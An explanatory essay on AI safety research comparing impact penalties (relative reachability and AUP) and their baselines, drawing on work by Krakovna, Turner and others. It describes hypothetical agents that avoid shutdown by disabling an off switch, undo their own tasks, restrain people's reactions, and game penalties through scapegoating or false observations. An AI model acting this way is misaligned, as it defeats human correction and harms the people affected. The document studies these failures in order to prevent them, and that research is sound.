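For relative reachability, the list contains every state, Vₓ(s) is the reachability of x from s, and every weight is 1/|S|. The function f is max(d, 0), which keeps losses and discards gains. For AUP, the list contains the auxiliary rewards, Vₓ is the ordinary value function for reward x, the weights are again equal, and f is the absolute value, |d|.

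The 2019 AUP formula uses Q-values instead of state values, but this makes little difference in a deterministic environment. The Q-value of an action is the reward in the current state plus γ times the value of the next state. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the state, the current reward is the same whether the agent acts or waits, so it cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from the other. This leaves γ times the difference in value between the state the agent reaches and the state it would have reached by waiting, which is the common form with the stepwise inaction baseline, apart from the scaling.

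Relative reachability is then a special case in which each state has its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else (an indicator reward). The agent must also be unable to return to the state later in the same episode. It then receives the reward of 1 at most once, on arrival, so the value of the reward is exactly the discounted reachability of that state.

Without that condition, the agent could stay in the target state and collect a point at every step. With γ = 0.99, a state where it can stay forever would be worth 100 points on arrival, and a state it can only pass through once would be worth 1, so the sum would give some states a hundred times the weight of others. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues solved this by capping the Q-values at 1.

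Other auxiliary rewards can produce penalties very different from those of relative reachability. Suppose a robot can recharge at either of two neighbouring sockets and ruins the first. Its ability to earn an auxiliary reward for being charged hardly changes, because it can use the other socket. Relative reachability penalises the loss of every state in which the first socket works, whether or not any goal depends on it. AUP therefore gives the designer more freedom, but it could fail to penalise the damage if none of the chosen goals needed that socket.

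AUP also scales better to large worlds. Relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states, while AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward. With 30 auxiliary rewards and the five actions on the boards, AUP stores 150 numbers per state. On a board with 50 states, AUP needs 7,500 numbers and relative reachability needs only 2,500. The two are equal at 150 states. With a million states, AUP needs 150 million numbers and relative reachability needs a trillion.

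AUP needs less computation because its list of goals is short. If relative reachability used 30 representative states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for larger worlds, its computation would grow in the same way. However, Turner and colleagues thought that learning AUP's random rewards would be impractical in complex worlds. A random reward gives similar states unrelated values, so what the agent learns about one state doesn't help it estimate the value of another.

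### Turner's three charges

In the September post, Turner criticized relative reachability for its baseline, its dependence on how the designer describes the world, and its failure to restrain the pursuit of power.

Turner's objection to the inaction baseline resembled Shah's worry that the comparison becomes less useful the longer an agent acts. Turner likened it to measuring the distance between two nonparallel lines, which grows as one moves along them. After a long time, the agent would be trying to preserve the opportunities of a course of events that the world was no longer following. He expected such an agent to be "incredibly clingy", meaning that it would interfere with events it did not cause. But reachability works with any baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues combined it with the stepwise baseline in their revision.

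The charge about power concerns the function f. Relative reachability uses max(d, 0), which ignores gains, so an agent can acquire new options without penalty. Turner thought the agent might even have a stronger reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach any state once switched off. Replacing max(d, 0) with |d| would penalise gains too, but the two groups disagreed about whether this was wise.

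By 2019, Turner and colleagues agreed that these two problems came from settings that designers could change. They expected relative reachability to pass all five of their gridworld tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute differences, and they attributed AUP's better results to its "better design choices". The 2018 tests could not have shown an advantage for AUP's central idea either, because Turner had used indicator rewards for the board states, and he acknowledged that AUP was essentially generalising relative reachability there.

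Turner's remaining objection was to the measure itself. He argued that relative reachability could not scale up without a sensible way to divide the world into states and a perfect measure of the distance between them. The basic definition doesn't require a distance between states, but it does depend on how the world is divided into them, as the earlier example of a vase with nine possible positions showed.

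AUP with random rewards has the same weakness. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in the reachable state with the highest reward, without discounting. If the only states are "intact" and "broken", the higher of the two rewards averages 2/3. After the vase breaks, only one state is left, and its reward averages 1/2, so the agent has lost a quarter of its ability to earn reward. If the designer records nine positions for the intact vase, the highest of the ten rewards averages 10/11, and the loss rises to 45 per cent. The penalty is 1.8 times as large, the same increase as under relative reachability.

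Turner and colleagues described AUP as independent of the state representation. That is true of the general formula, which works with any reward functions, including ones based only on what the agent observes. It isn't true of the random rewards in their main experiments, which they defined state by state. So the charge identifies a real advantage of AUP, but only if the designer can find good auxiliary rewards that don't rely on a list of states. (The two groups also disagreed about whether impact concerns the state of the world at all.)

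### Krakovna's breakdown

In a reply to Turner's post, Krakovna described the penalty on gains as the biggest difference between the methods and the stepwise baseline as another important one. In a further comment, she broke all the existing proposals down into four design choices, which researchers could in principle combine freely.

| Design choice | Relative reachability in 2018 | AUP in 2018 |
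|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Inaction since the start | Inaction instead of the latest action, with inaction rollouts |
| Core of the deviation measure | Reachability of states | Ability to achieve other goals |
| Function applied to the differences | Decrease-only | Absolute difference |
| Scaling of the penalty | Set by hand | A unit of impact |

The older low-impact proposals also fit this scheme, with a distance between states as the core measure.

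Comparing the two complete methods couldn't settle the argument because they differed in all four rows of the breakdown. If one passed a test and the other failed it, any of the four choices might be responsible. Krakovna called for an ablation study, in which researchers change one component at a time and see which results change.

Turner welcomed the breakdown but doubted that every combination would work. He worried that relative reachability with a penalty on gains would give the agent a strong incentive to stop people from responding to its actions in new ways, because their responses would make new states reachable. Krakovna thought the stepwise baseline would remove any reason to interfere after the action, since the baseline would then include people's reactions.

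## Why does the choice of baseline make an agent interfere or undo its own work?

An impact penalty falls whenever the current state gets closer to the baseline, however that happens. The agent can keep the two close by avoiding damage, as the designer intends. It can also prevent changes that people or natural processes would otherwise make (interference), or undo the result of its own task after collecting the reward (offsetting). The baseline largely determines which of these behaviors lowers the penalty.

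Krakovna and colleagues built two conveyor-belt boards, Sushi and Vase, to test whether an agent interferes or undoes its own work. The belt moves one cell to the right after each of the agent's actions, and an episode lasts 20 steps. At the end of the belt, a diner eats the sushi on one board, and the vase falls off and breaks on the other. The agent can push either object off the belt by stepping down into its cell. It earns 50 points for pushing the vase off and nothing for pushing the sushi off. In the June 2018 version, that reward was the only difference between the two boards.

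### The starting state and the diner's sushi

Under the starting-state baseline, the diner's meal adds to the agent's penalty, because once the diner has eaten, the agent can't reach the starting state or any other state in which the dish is still full.

Suppose that half of all states contain a full dish, that the diner eats after five steps, and that the agent receives the undiscounted relative reachability penalty at every step. If the agent leaves the dish alone, it loses 0.5β at each of the remaining 15 steps, or 7.5β in total. If it takes the dish off the belt, the diner never eats and the agent loses almost nothing. The original Sushi board offered no reward for anything, so any β above zero gave the agent a reason to take the sushi.

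This problem can arise without a living person. In *Conservative Agency*, a version of their AUP paper, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out that the starting-state baseline can penalise the movement of a clock's hands. They argue that each baseline rests on an assumption about what has arranged the world well. A designer who chooses the starting state assumes everything was in its proper place when the agent was switched on. That may be true of a room full of vases, but not of a restaurant where the food has just arrived.

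The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to keep the object away from the end of the belt. It therefore fails on Sushi but does well on the Vase board, where that is the task. The baseline is also easy to implement, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged, because the designer can record one state instead of simulating a world without the agent.

### Inaction and the rescued vase

The inaction baseline removes the agent's motive to steal the sushi. The diner would have eaten it even without the agent, so the meal is part of the baseline and adds nothing to the penalty. A designer who chooses this baseline assumes that the processes already under way at the start, such as cooking, eating and the movement of conveyor belts, will turn out well if the agent leaves them alone.

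An agent with no motive to interfere can still do so by accident if interfering carries no penalty. In the June 2018 experiments, the agent with undiscounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline sometimes pushed the sushi off the belt by accidentally stepping down twice at the start of an episode. The diner's meal was still reachable, so the penalty was zero and the agent had no reason to put the dish back. Krakovna and colleagues expected discounted reachability to fix this, because it penalizes the delay.

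With the inaction baseline, an agent also receives no penalty for damage that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car that would crash if the agent did nothing. The car is wrecked in the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

On the Vase board, the vase is broken in the baseline. If the agent rescues the vase, the world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent collects the reward once, but it can receive a penalty at every remaining step.

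Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the agent takes the vase off the belt in two steps and then loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. Putting the vase back takes three moves, and the agent loses 1 point for the effort of each. The belt then carries the vase to the end, and the vase breaks five steps after the rescue.

| Plan | Reward | Impact penalty | Effort of putting it back | Total |
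|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | 50 | 18 | 0 | 32 |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 50 | 5 | 3 | 42 |

The designer wants the agent to leave the vase safe, but the agent scores 10 points more by putting it back. Changing the size of the penalty helps only if the penalty becomes very small. If the agent loses *p* points per step, it rescues the vase and leaves it safe when *p* is below about 0.23. Between 0.23 and 9.4 it rescues the vase and puts it back, and above 9.4 it never touches the vase.

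On the actual board, the agent loses no reward by moving, so even the smallest impact penalty makes putting the vase back worthwhile. In the June 2018 experiments, the agent with the low-impact penalty put the vase back when β was below a certain value, and above that value it never took the vase off the belt.

The same problem arises in examples without conveyor belts. In Krakovna's (2019) slides, an agent saves a vase from a dog and then undoes the rescue. Turner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for saving things people have thrown away by mistake. It could save a vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

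### Why one form of relative reachability escapes

Whether the agent offsets also depends on how the penalty measures the difference from the baseline. Consider a simplified Vase board with two states, "intact" and "broken". In the baseline, the vase is already broken, so only "broken" is reachable. After the rescue, both states are reachable, since the agent can still put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted, decrease-only relative reachability penalizes only states that have become unreachable relative to the baseline. There are none here, so the penalty is zero and gives the agent no reason to offset.

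With discounting, "broken" is slightly harder to reach after the rescue than from the baseline, where the vase is already broken. If breaking the vase would take five steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of "broken" is 0.951 instead of 1. The average loss over the two states is about 0.025 at each step. This penalty is small, but the agent can remove it by breaking the vase, and it has enough reason to do so on a board where moving carries no penalty.

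An absolute-difference penalty gives the agent a much stronger motive to undo the rescue. The rescue makes "intact" reachable when it would otherwise have been unreachable, a difference of 1, so the agent is penalised for preserving the option its task was meant to save. Even without discounting, the average difference over the two states is 0.5 at each step.

The undiscounted, decrease-only form avoids offsetting on other boards too, at least in deterministic worlds. Any state the agent can reach after an action was already reachable before it. The agent therefore can't regain a lost option by undoing its work, and a penalty that counts only lost options gives it no reason to try. But this form also ignores delays and repairable damage, which is why the agent left the sushi off the belt.

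*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a 2019 summary on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the baseline. The choice of baseline creates motives to interfere and to offset, which a suitable deviation measure can block. However, the choice of baseline can't compensate for a poor deviation measure. For example, unreachability fails on the box board with all three baselines.

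### When should an agent undo its work?

The two conveyor-belt boards show why an agent should sometimes undo its own actions. An agent that has accidentally pushed the sushi off the belt should put it back, but one that has rescued the vase should leave it off. In the June 2018 version, the boards differed only in the reward for taking the object off. Once the agent has done so and collected any reward, its situation is the same on both boards, so a penalty that ignores the task gives it the same incentive to put the object back or leave it. Discounted reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues had hoped would make the agent return the sushi, also makes it return the vase.

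Krakovna later generalized this point in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), where she argued that undoing an effect is bad only if the effect is part of the task. An agent that opens the front door to go to the store should close it on the way out, because an open door isn't part of the errand and might let strangers in.

Krakovna proposed keeping the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer would reward every state in which the vase is intact, instead of rewarding the rescue once. If the designer in the earlier example spreads the 50 points evenly over the 18 remaining steps, the agent gets about 2.8 points for each step the vase is intact. Leaving the vase safe still gives a total of 32, but putting it back now gives only about 6, because the agent gets the reward for just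 five steps. She thought it reasonable to rely on the reward for this, since the reward is supposed to describe what the agent should do, even if it can't list everything the agent should avoid.

For cases where the designer can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the outcome would be compared with a world where the agent does nothing from that moment on and the vase stays intact. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the designer also gives small rewards for progress, as many do to speed up learning, the baseline restarts before the task is done.

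### Penalising each action once

In 2018 and 2019, the two groups addressed offsetting with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty for the difference. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase intact and off the belt, so the baseline now includes the intact vase and the agent receives no further penalty for it.

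With a penalty of 1 point for the rescue, the agent ends up with 49 points if it leaves the vase alone afterward. If putting the vase back adds another point of penalty and takes 3 points of effort, the total drops to 45. The agent receives the rescue penalty at the time of the rescue and cannot cancel it later.

Turner gave this argument in general form in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The penalty for each action is a sum of absolute values, so it can't be negative, and taking another action can't reduce the total penalty. A decrease-only penalty can't be negative either, so the stepwise baseline prevents this kind of offsetting with both deviation measures.

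The stepwise baseline also removes the motive to steal the sushi. At every step, the dish would continue towards the diner if the agent did nothing, so letting it pass adds no penalty. According to Turner and colleagues, this baseline rests on the assumption that the world keeps rearranging itself in response to what the agent does. They tested for both problems on two boards based on other researchers' work. On one, the agent can block a pallet moving towards a person. The other is a version of the Vase board.

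In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, Turner said that he often came back to the idea of dropping the no-op and comparing each new state with the previous one, but that this gives the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The agent has many options while it is running and none afterwards, so being switched off counts as an enormous change. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, if someone is about to switch the agent off, it would also be switched off if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for letting this happen. Comparing with the previous state would also bring back the sushi problem, because the state changes when the diner eats.

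### Offsetting arranged in advance

Turner called putting the vase back after the rescue *ex post* offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents this, but an agent may still be able to arrange the reversal before it acts, which he called *ex ante* offsetting. In his example, the agent presses one button, and a machine rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt. The agent collects the reward for the rescue, but the vase breaks whether or not the agent presses the button. If the penalty is based on the eventual outcome, pressing the button seems to change very little, and the agent takes no further action that could be penalized separately.

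Turner found it hard to say exactly which plans this term should cover. Some people had suggested an agent that gives a patient a cancer cure which also kills the patient when the cancer would have. He wasn't sure that this counted, because he doubted that the effects of one action could be cleanly separated. He also worried about going too far the other way. If a designer penalised every later movement of a machine separately, an agent could hardly build a self-driving car to take somebody to work.

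In the September post, Turner proposed a remedy called intent verification, based on the idea that an agent pursuing its task should act only when acting brings the task closer than doing nothing would. Rescuing the vase passes this test, but building a mechanism to put it back fails because the mechanism contributes nothing to the rescue. Turner's rule adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that fails the test. Since the agent can score at most 1 for its task, a plan containing such an action is never worthwhile.

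The test was also meant to catch other tricks, such as delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or building a device that feeds the agent false observations so that its abilities appear unchanged. It works best when actions are very small. If a single action is as broad as "go to the store and buy food", the agent can hide an offsetting step inside it. For such cases, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and taking the action that an agent with no impact penalty would choose. The agent would then follow the most effective plan until its impact became too large, and stop. He conceded that even the version for small actions might be too strict, but he preferred that to a test that was too lax.

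Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the earlier low-impact proposal, objected that the test would also reject caution. Suppose an agent orders one paperclip from a machine, which then asks the agent to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming is exactly what a low-impact agent should do, but it doesn't lead to any more paperclips. Armstrong argued that any plan less ambitious than the most effective one contains steps like this if it is divided finely enough. The test would then fail to distinguish a careful agent from one that was evading the penalty.

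Turner replied that a gentle plan can still be better than doing nothing. Making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that avoids crushing a baby is less likely to be switched off. This is true of the plan as a whole, but his test applies to each step, and the step where the agent turns down more paperclips still seems to fail it.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the agent could carry out its plan equally well at any time. Starting now would then bring the goal no closer than waiting, so the first step would fail intent verification until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that the agent would wait, but didn't expect the situation to be common. Intent verification was promising but had unsolved problems, and the short AUP formula published in 2019 does not include it.

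### How people react to the agent

People can also change the world in response to what the agent does. Earlier in 2018, Turner had considered an agent that pushes a vase aside, within reach of a person who then decides to break it. If the penalty counts the breakage, the agent has a reason to keep people away from vases and anything else they might change in response to its actions. If the penalty leaves out whatever people choose to do, the agent can avoid it by persuading or threatening them into doing the damage, which Turner called scapegoating.

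To avoid both problems, a measure would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that moves a vase which someone then decides to break. Turner couldn't see how to do this without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He recalled in the September post that the dilemma had seemed to him strong evidence that impact had no simple definition.

Krakovna doubted that an agent penalised for people's reactions would necessarily try to restrain them, because immobilising people is itself a large effect. She thought the penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid influencing them unduly. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count preventing human activity as an effect without giving the agent a strong motive to offset.

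Turner also questioned what the inaction baseline would contain. He thought it quite plausible that if the agent did nothing, people would decide the design didn't work and try another AI, though people tend to imagine that everyone would just get on with their lives. The agent would then have to compare its effects with a world shaped by that other AI.

After Turner published AUP, he and Krakovna returned to the question of how people react to an agent's actions. Suppose a robot delivers a tin of paint to a woman, who then repaints her fence. Without the robot, the fence would have kept its old colour, so under the inaction baseline the new colour can add to the robot's penalty at every step. This gives the robot a reason to take away her brush. The inaction baseline can therefore lead the robot to stop what people do in response to it, though it gives the robot no reason to stop what they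 would have done anyway.

Krakovna's answer was the stepwise baseline. Once the robot has delivered the paint, the woman will repaint the fence even if the robot does nothing more, so letting her continue adds no penalty.

Turner's remaining concern was what the robot might do before the delivery. If it simulates the consequences of each action, as AUP did in 2018, the penalty for delivering the paint includes the repainted fence. Krakovna thought this was desirable overall, because the robot would prefer ways of doing its task that led people to change less, and it couldn't avoid a penalty by causing damage indirectly. Turner agreed that this would be good if the robot behaved as a reasonable person would, but warned that it might also restrict people's reactions in advance, as much as it could. For example, it could lock the shed where the woman keeps her brushes before delivering the paint.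 If locking the shed adds 1 point to the penalty and the repainted fence would add 5, locking it lowers the total penalty by 4 points.

Turner thought AUP made this less likely, because it measures changes in the agent's abilities, not in details such as the colour of a fence. But he didn't think this was enough, and relied on intent verification to rule out such plans. Locking the shed would fail that test because it doesn't help to deliver the paint. Without the test, AUP discourages the robot from locking the shed only by penalizing it, and in this example the penalty is too small.

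## What goes wrong when each action is compared with doing nothing?

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the state just before that action. An agent therefore gains nothing by undoing its earlier work, but the penalty can also miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. Just after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. When the vase finally falls, it was already on the belt one step earlier, so it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step. As Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, the baseline then includes the breakage.

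With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent can destroy the vase and receive a total penalty of zero. Putting the vase on the belt is not penalized, because every state remains reachable while the agent still has time to take it off. Waiting is never penalized either, so the agent can then let the vase break.

Relative reachability and AUP can detect some delayed damage as soon as the agent makes it inevitable, because both depend on what the agent could still achieve. In her July 2020 post on baselines, written as Vika, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase is still whole one step later, so a measure that only checked whether it was broken would miss the damage. But if the agent can't catch the vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase stays intact, and both measures detect that loss immediately. They miss damage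 that the agent could still prevent and then doesn't.

### Inaction rollouts

Both groups dealt with delayed effects by using inaction rollouts. The agent simulates two futures in which it does nothing further, one starting from the state after its action and the other from the state it would be in had it waited. The vase breaks in the first future and survives in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

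Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment. In their experiments, the agents that used rollouts had a perfect model of the board, which they used to simulate taking the action and then waiting until time step 9, where they compared the auxiliary Q-values. The exact length of the rollout didn't affect the results as long as it left time for the relevant events. However, this comparison doesn't count damage that the agent could still prevent at the chosen step.

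Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps instead. In the common formula for both measures, they replace each value Vₓ(s) with a rollout value:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [ Vₓ(s) + γ · Vₓ(I(s)) + γ² · Vₓ(I(I(s))) + … ]

Here I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so if a value never changes, its rollout value is the same.

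Let x be the state in which the vase stands safely on the floor, and let Vₓ be undiscounted reachability. If the agent leaves the vase alone, x stays reachable forever and its rollout value is 1. If the agent puts the vase on the belt and it breaks *n* steps later, x is reachable for only those *n* steps, so its rollout value is 1 − γⁿ and the loss is γⁿ. The sum has no cut-off, but because of discounting, damage in the distant future hardly counts. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps, 0.37 after a hundred and less than 0.01 after five hundred.

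The agent doesn't have to simulate an endless future, because the sum satisfies a recursive formula:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

(In the paper, the recursion has 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which doesn't match the sum.) The recursion assumes a deterministic environment, in which doing nothing in a given state always leads to the same next state. That assumption fails on Turner's off-switch board, so Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline there and referred readers to Turner's.

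### The off switch

On that board, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. Turner and colleagues used a simplified version to show how badly a one-step comparison can go wrong. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent is running, and γ is 0.996, their default.

If the agent disables the switch now, it runs forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, and the paper gives this a value of γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. But an agent that kept doing nothing would be off after two steps and could collect no more points. Compared with that outcome, the penalty is 250.

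The error comes from the definition of a Q-value. Q(s, ∅) is the value of waiting once and then acting as well as possible for the auxiliary reward, and the best thing an agent can do for a reward that pays for running is to disable the switch. The formula thus compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later. (The paper's figures leave out the point for the step spent waiting. Since the agent is running during that step, it arguably earns that point too, which would bring the penalty down to zero.)

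The difference is large enough to change what the agent does. With λ at two thirds, finishing the task is worth a third of a point, as explained earlier. If Scale is 249, the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is 0.003 points, so the agent disables it and finishes. The penalty based on shutdown is 0.67 points, more than finishing is worth, so the agent lets itself be switched off. In the experiments, AUP without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, while AUP with rollouts accepted shutdown at the default setting.

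Researchers still use the one-step form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and measures the change an action makes as Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅). On its own, this difference captures little of any effect that the agent could bring about or prevent equally well one step later.

### When doing nothing is a disaster

Rollouts assume that the agent never acts again. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the agent would have prevented. They suggested simulating the future after the action with some other policy, such as the one the agent is following.

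Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. In the earlier example, the agent can spill coffee in a car without penalty because the car would otherwise crash. Krakovna and colleagues set the example on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing at any point will crash. If the baseline is instead inaction starting while the car is parked, the car never crashes and the spill is penalized. But Lindner and colleagues noted that this doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

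With inaction rollouts, an agent can be penalized just for driving. Each time it turns the wheel, it avoids a crash that would have happened if it had done nothing, and an absolute-difference penalty counts the options it preserves as a change, so the agent is penalized again at every bend. Krakovna later described this as a general problem with inaction rollouts that needed fixing. A decrease-only penalty doesn't penalize the agent for steering, but it still doesn't penalize it for spilling the coffee either.

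The obvious remedy is to replace doing nothing with a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as the default, but found it hard to define such a default without reference to the task. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy that behaves in a normal, unambitious way, and comparing each action with what it would do. Lindner and colleagues thought experts could sometimes write a safe default policy by hand, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They considered the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control, and thought it had to be solved before anyone used impact penalties for such tasks.

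Doing nothing has nevertheless remained the usual baseline in research on side effects, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The paper also cites a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to replace inaction with an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy's baseline is meant for judging performance rather than measuring impact, but in the winding-road example it would leave a human steering.

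Lindner and colleagues raised a further difficulty, which arises even when inaction is harmless. In a chaotic environment, small causes have large effects, so a robot that crosses a room may alter next month's weather. The future in which it moved then differs greatly from the one in which it stood still, whichever inaction baseline the designer uses. A strong penalty therefore stops the robot from doing anything, while a penalty weak enough to let it move may no longer deter real damage. The problem gets worse as the robot gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions, because it finds more of these differences.

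Lindner and colleagues saw some promise in Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of two particular futures. If next month's weather is already unpredictable, the robot's walk may leave the probability of rain almost unchanged even though it changes whether rain falls on a given day. They knew of no working method for making this comparison.

### Is any comparison natural?

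In later comments, Rohin Shah and Krakovna discussed whether people's sense of impact favours one baseline. Shah thought that people find news impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. This suggested comparing their situation now with that before the news, which would make the previous state the natural baseline.

Krakovna replied that this measures the total impact on a person from every source. She imagined riding a crowded bus where one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. A comparison with her state before the ride counts both the stepped-on foot and the stolen wallet. To find the first passenger's impact alone, she would compare what happened with a ride on which he did nothing and the second passenger still stole the wallet. An impact penalty should apply only to what the agent causes, so she preferred comparison with inaction.

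Shah suggested comparing what the agent does with what the person expected it to do. This gives the same answer as Krakovna's method on the bus, because nobody expects a particular stranger to steal their wallet, but the two methods differ on the road. If each driver's impact is measured against doing nothing, the baseline is a world in which the other drivers are all unconscious at the wheel, with accidents everywhere and a huge traffic jam. Ordinary drivers would then have an enormous impact on Shah just by continuing to drive. Under his alternative, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls unconscious has a large one.

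Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline had problems and was probably not the final answer. She pointed out that if the baseline were inaction from the start, the other driver would never have left the garage. Shah asked when a person's baseline should start, since a human life has nothing like the start of an episode. He added that the roads would always be empty in that baseline, so he would always feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

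Shah's own proposal was no easier to implement. Krakovna pointed out that the designer would have to find out what people expect, and that one person may hold conflicting expectations. Shah agreed, and said he had been describing what people call impactful, not claiming that it would make a good penalty. He suspected that there might be no natural baseline. Krakovna thought it was an open question whether any baseline could meet all the requirements.

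The previous-state baseline would be much easier to compute than people's expectations, but Turner objected that it encourages the agent to avoid shutdown. In the off-switch example, it produces the reverse of the penalties Turner wanted. Before shutdown, the agent can still disable the switch, so its ability to keep running is worth 250 points. If it lets itself be switched off, that value falls to 0 and the penalty is 250. If it disables the switch, its ability hardly changes and the penalty is close to zero.

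### The door and the pedestrian

In 2020 Krakovna argued that the stepwise baseline has a problem that rollouts don't solve. If a task requires an action that will cause damage later, the agent has no reason to prevent the damage once it has taken the action.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the earlier example of the agent that opens the front door to go to the store. In this version, the wind will knock over a vase inside if the agent leaves the door open.

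When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout, so the agent incurs a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase is still intact, but the wind will break it if the agent does nothing, so the new baseline includes a broken vase. Walking away without closing the door therefore adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the first penalty.

Suppose the penalty for the vase is 10 points and closing the door takes 1 point of effort. For simplicity, the inaction baseline here applies its penalty once, at the end.

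| What the agent does after opening the door | Effort | Penalty with stepwise baseline and rollouts | Penalty with inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it open | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Closes it | 1 | 10 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 10 points for leaving the door open and 11 for closing it. The 11 assumes a decrease-only penalty; an absolute-difference penalty would subtract another 10 points for saving the vase. With the inaction baseline, the agent loses 10 points for leaving the door open and 1 for closing it. Raising the weight of the stepwise penalty doesn't help, because the agent would then stay at home.

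The second example has higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road, where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

1. The agent accelerates. If it did nothing more, the car would roll through the red light and hit the pedestrian, so the agent incurs the penalty for the collision at this point.
2. The car reaches the light at a constant speed. Doing nothing now leads to the collision, so driving on adds no penalty.
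3. The agent could brake and set off again after the pedestrian has crossed. This brings no refund, delays the reward, and would probably incur a penalty of its own.

The agent runs the red light. If the baseline were instead a world where the agent had done nothing from the start, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian would cross safely, so the agent would have a reason to brake.

But that baseline also leads an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna concluded that the stepwise baseline can't separate this harmful offsetting from useful offsetting, such as braking or closing the door, because it removes the incentive for both. The starting-state baseline avoids this tradeoff but brings back interference.

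Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind therefore recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the episode, returning to the baseline they had used in June 2018. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they relied on the remedy described earlier, which rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete.

Lindner and colleagues had three objections to that remedy:

- States in which the task is complete may have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to keep the agent from leaving such a state may also outweigh the penalty for those side effects.
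- Many tasks have no state that counts as completion, because the agent earns its reward little by little.
- An agent that goes on collecting reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues considered offsetting still unsolved, and proposed distinguishing good from bad offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the completed task causes, but could undo anything else. A rescued vase is intact because of the rescue, so the agent must not return it to the belt. The wind gets in because the door is open, not because the agent reached the store, so the agent may close the door. This approach requires a causal graph and a clear goal state, and they left tasks without these to future work.

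Going back to the inaction baseline also has a practical drawback, because the agent must then know how many steps have passed since the start. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, so it has the Markov property that standard learning methods rely on. Krakovna suggested sampling one baseline state from the simulated future without the agent and using it throughout, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing that future with the one under the agent's policy. The second option requires a complete model of the environment, while inaction rollouts only require predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

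### Objections in the comments

Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed that an impact measure must account for what things mean to people, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to cancel any delayed effect, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect matters. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, removes more options than startling a pigeon.

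Koen Holtman, another commenter, asked whether counting lost options could reproduce the way people value humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna agreed that an agent would probably need some knowledge of these values, but hoped it could learn them by observing how people have arranged the world.

Adam Shimi wondered whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since doing nothing is sometimes right and sometimes kills a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, so if someone dies while an agent is switched off, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. This is a good defence of a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. It works less well for the stepwise baseline, because in the red-light example the default is deadly only because the agent has already set the car moving.

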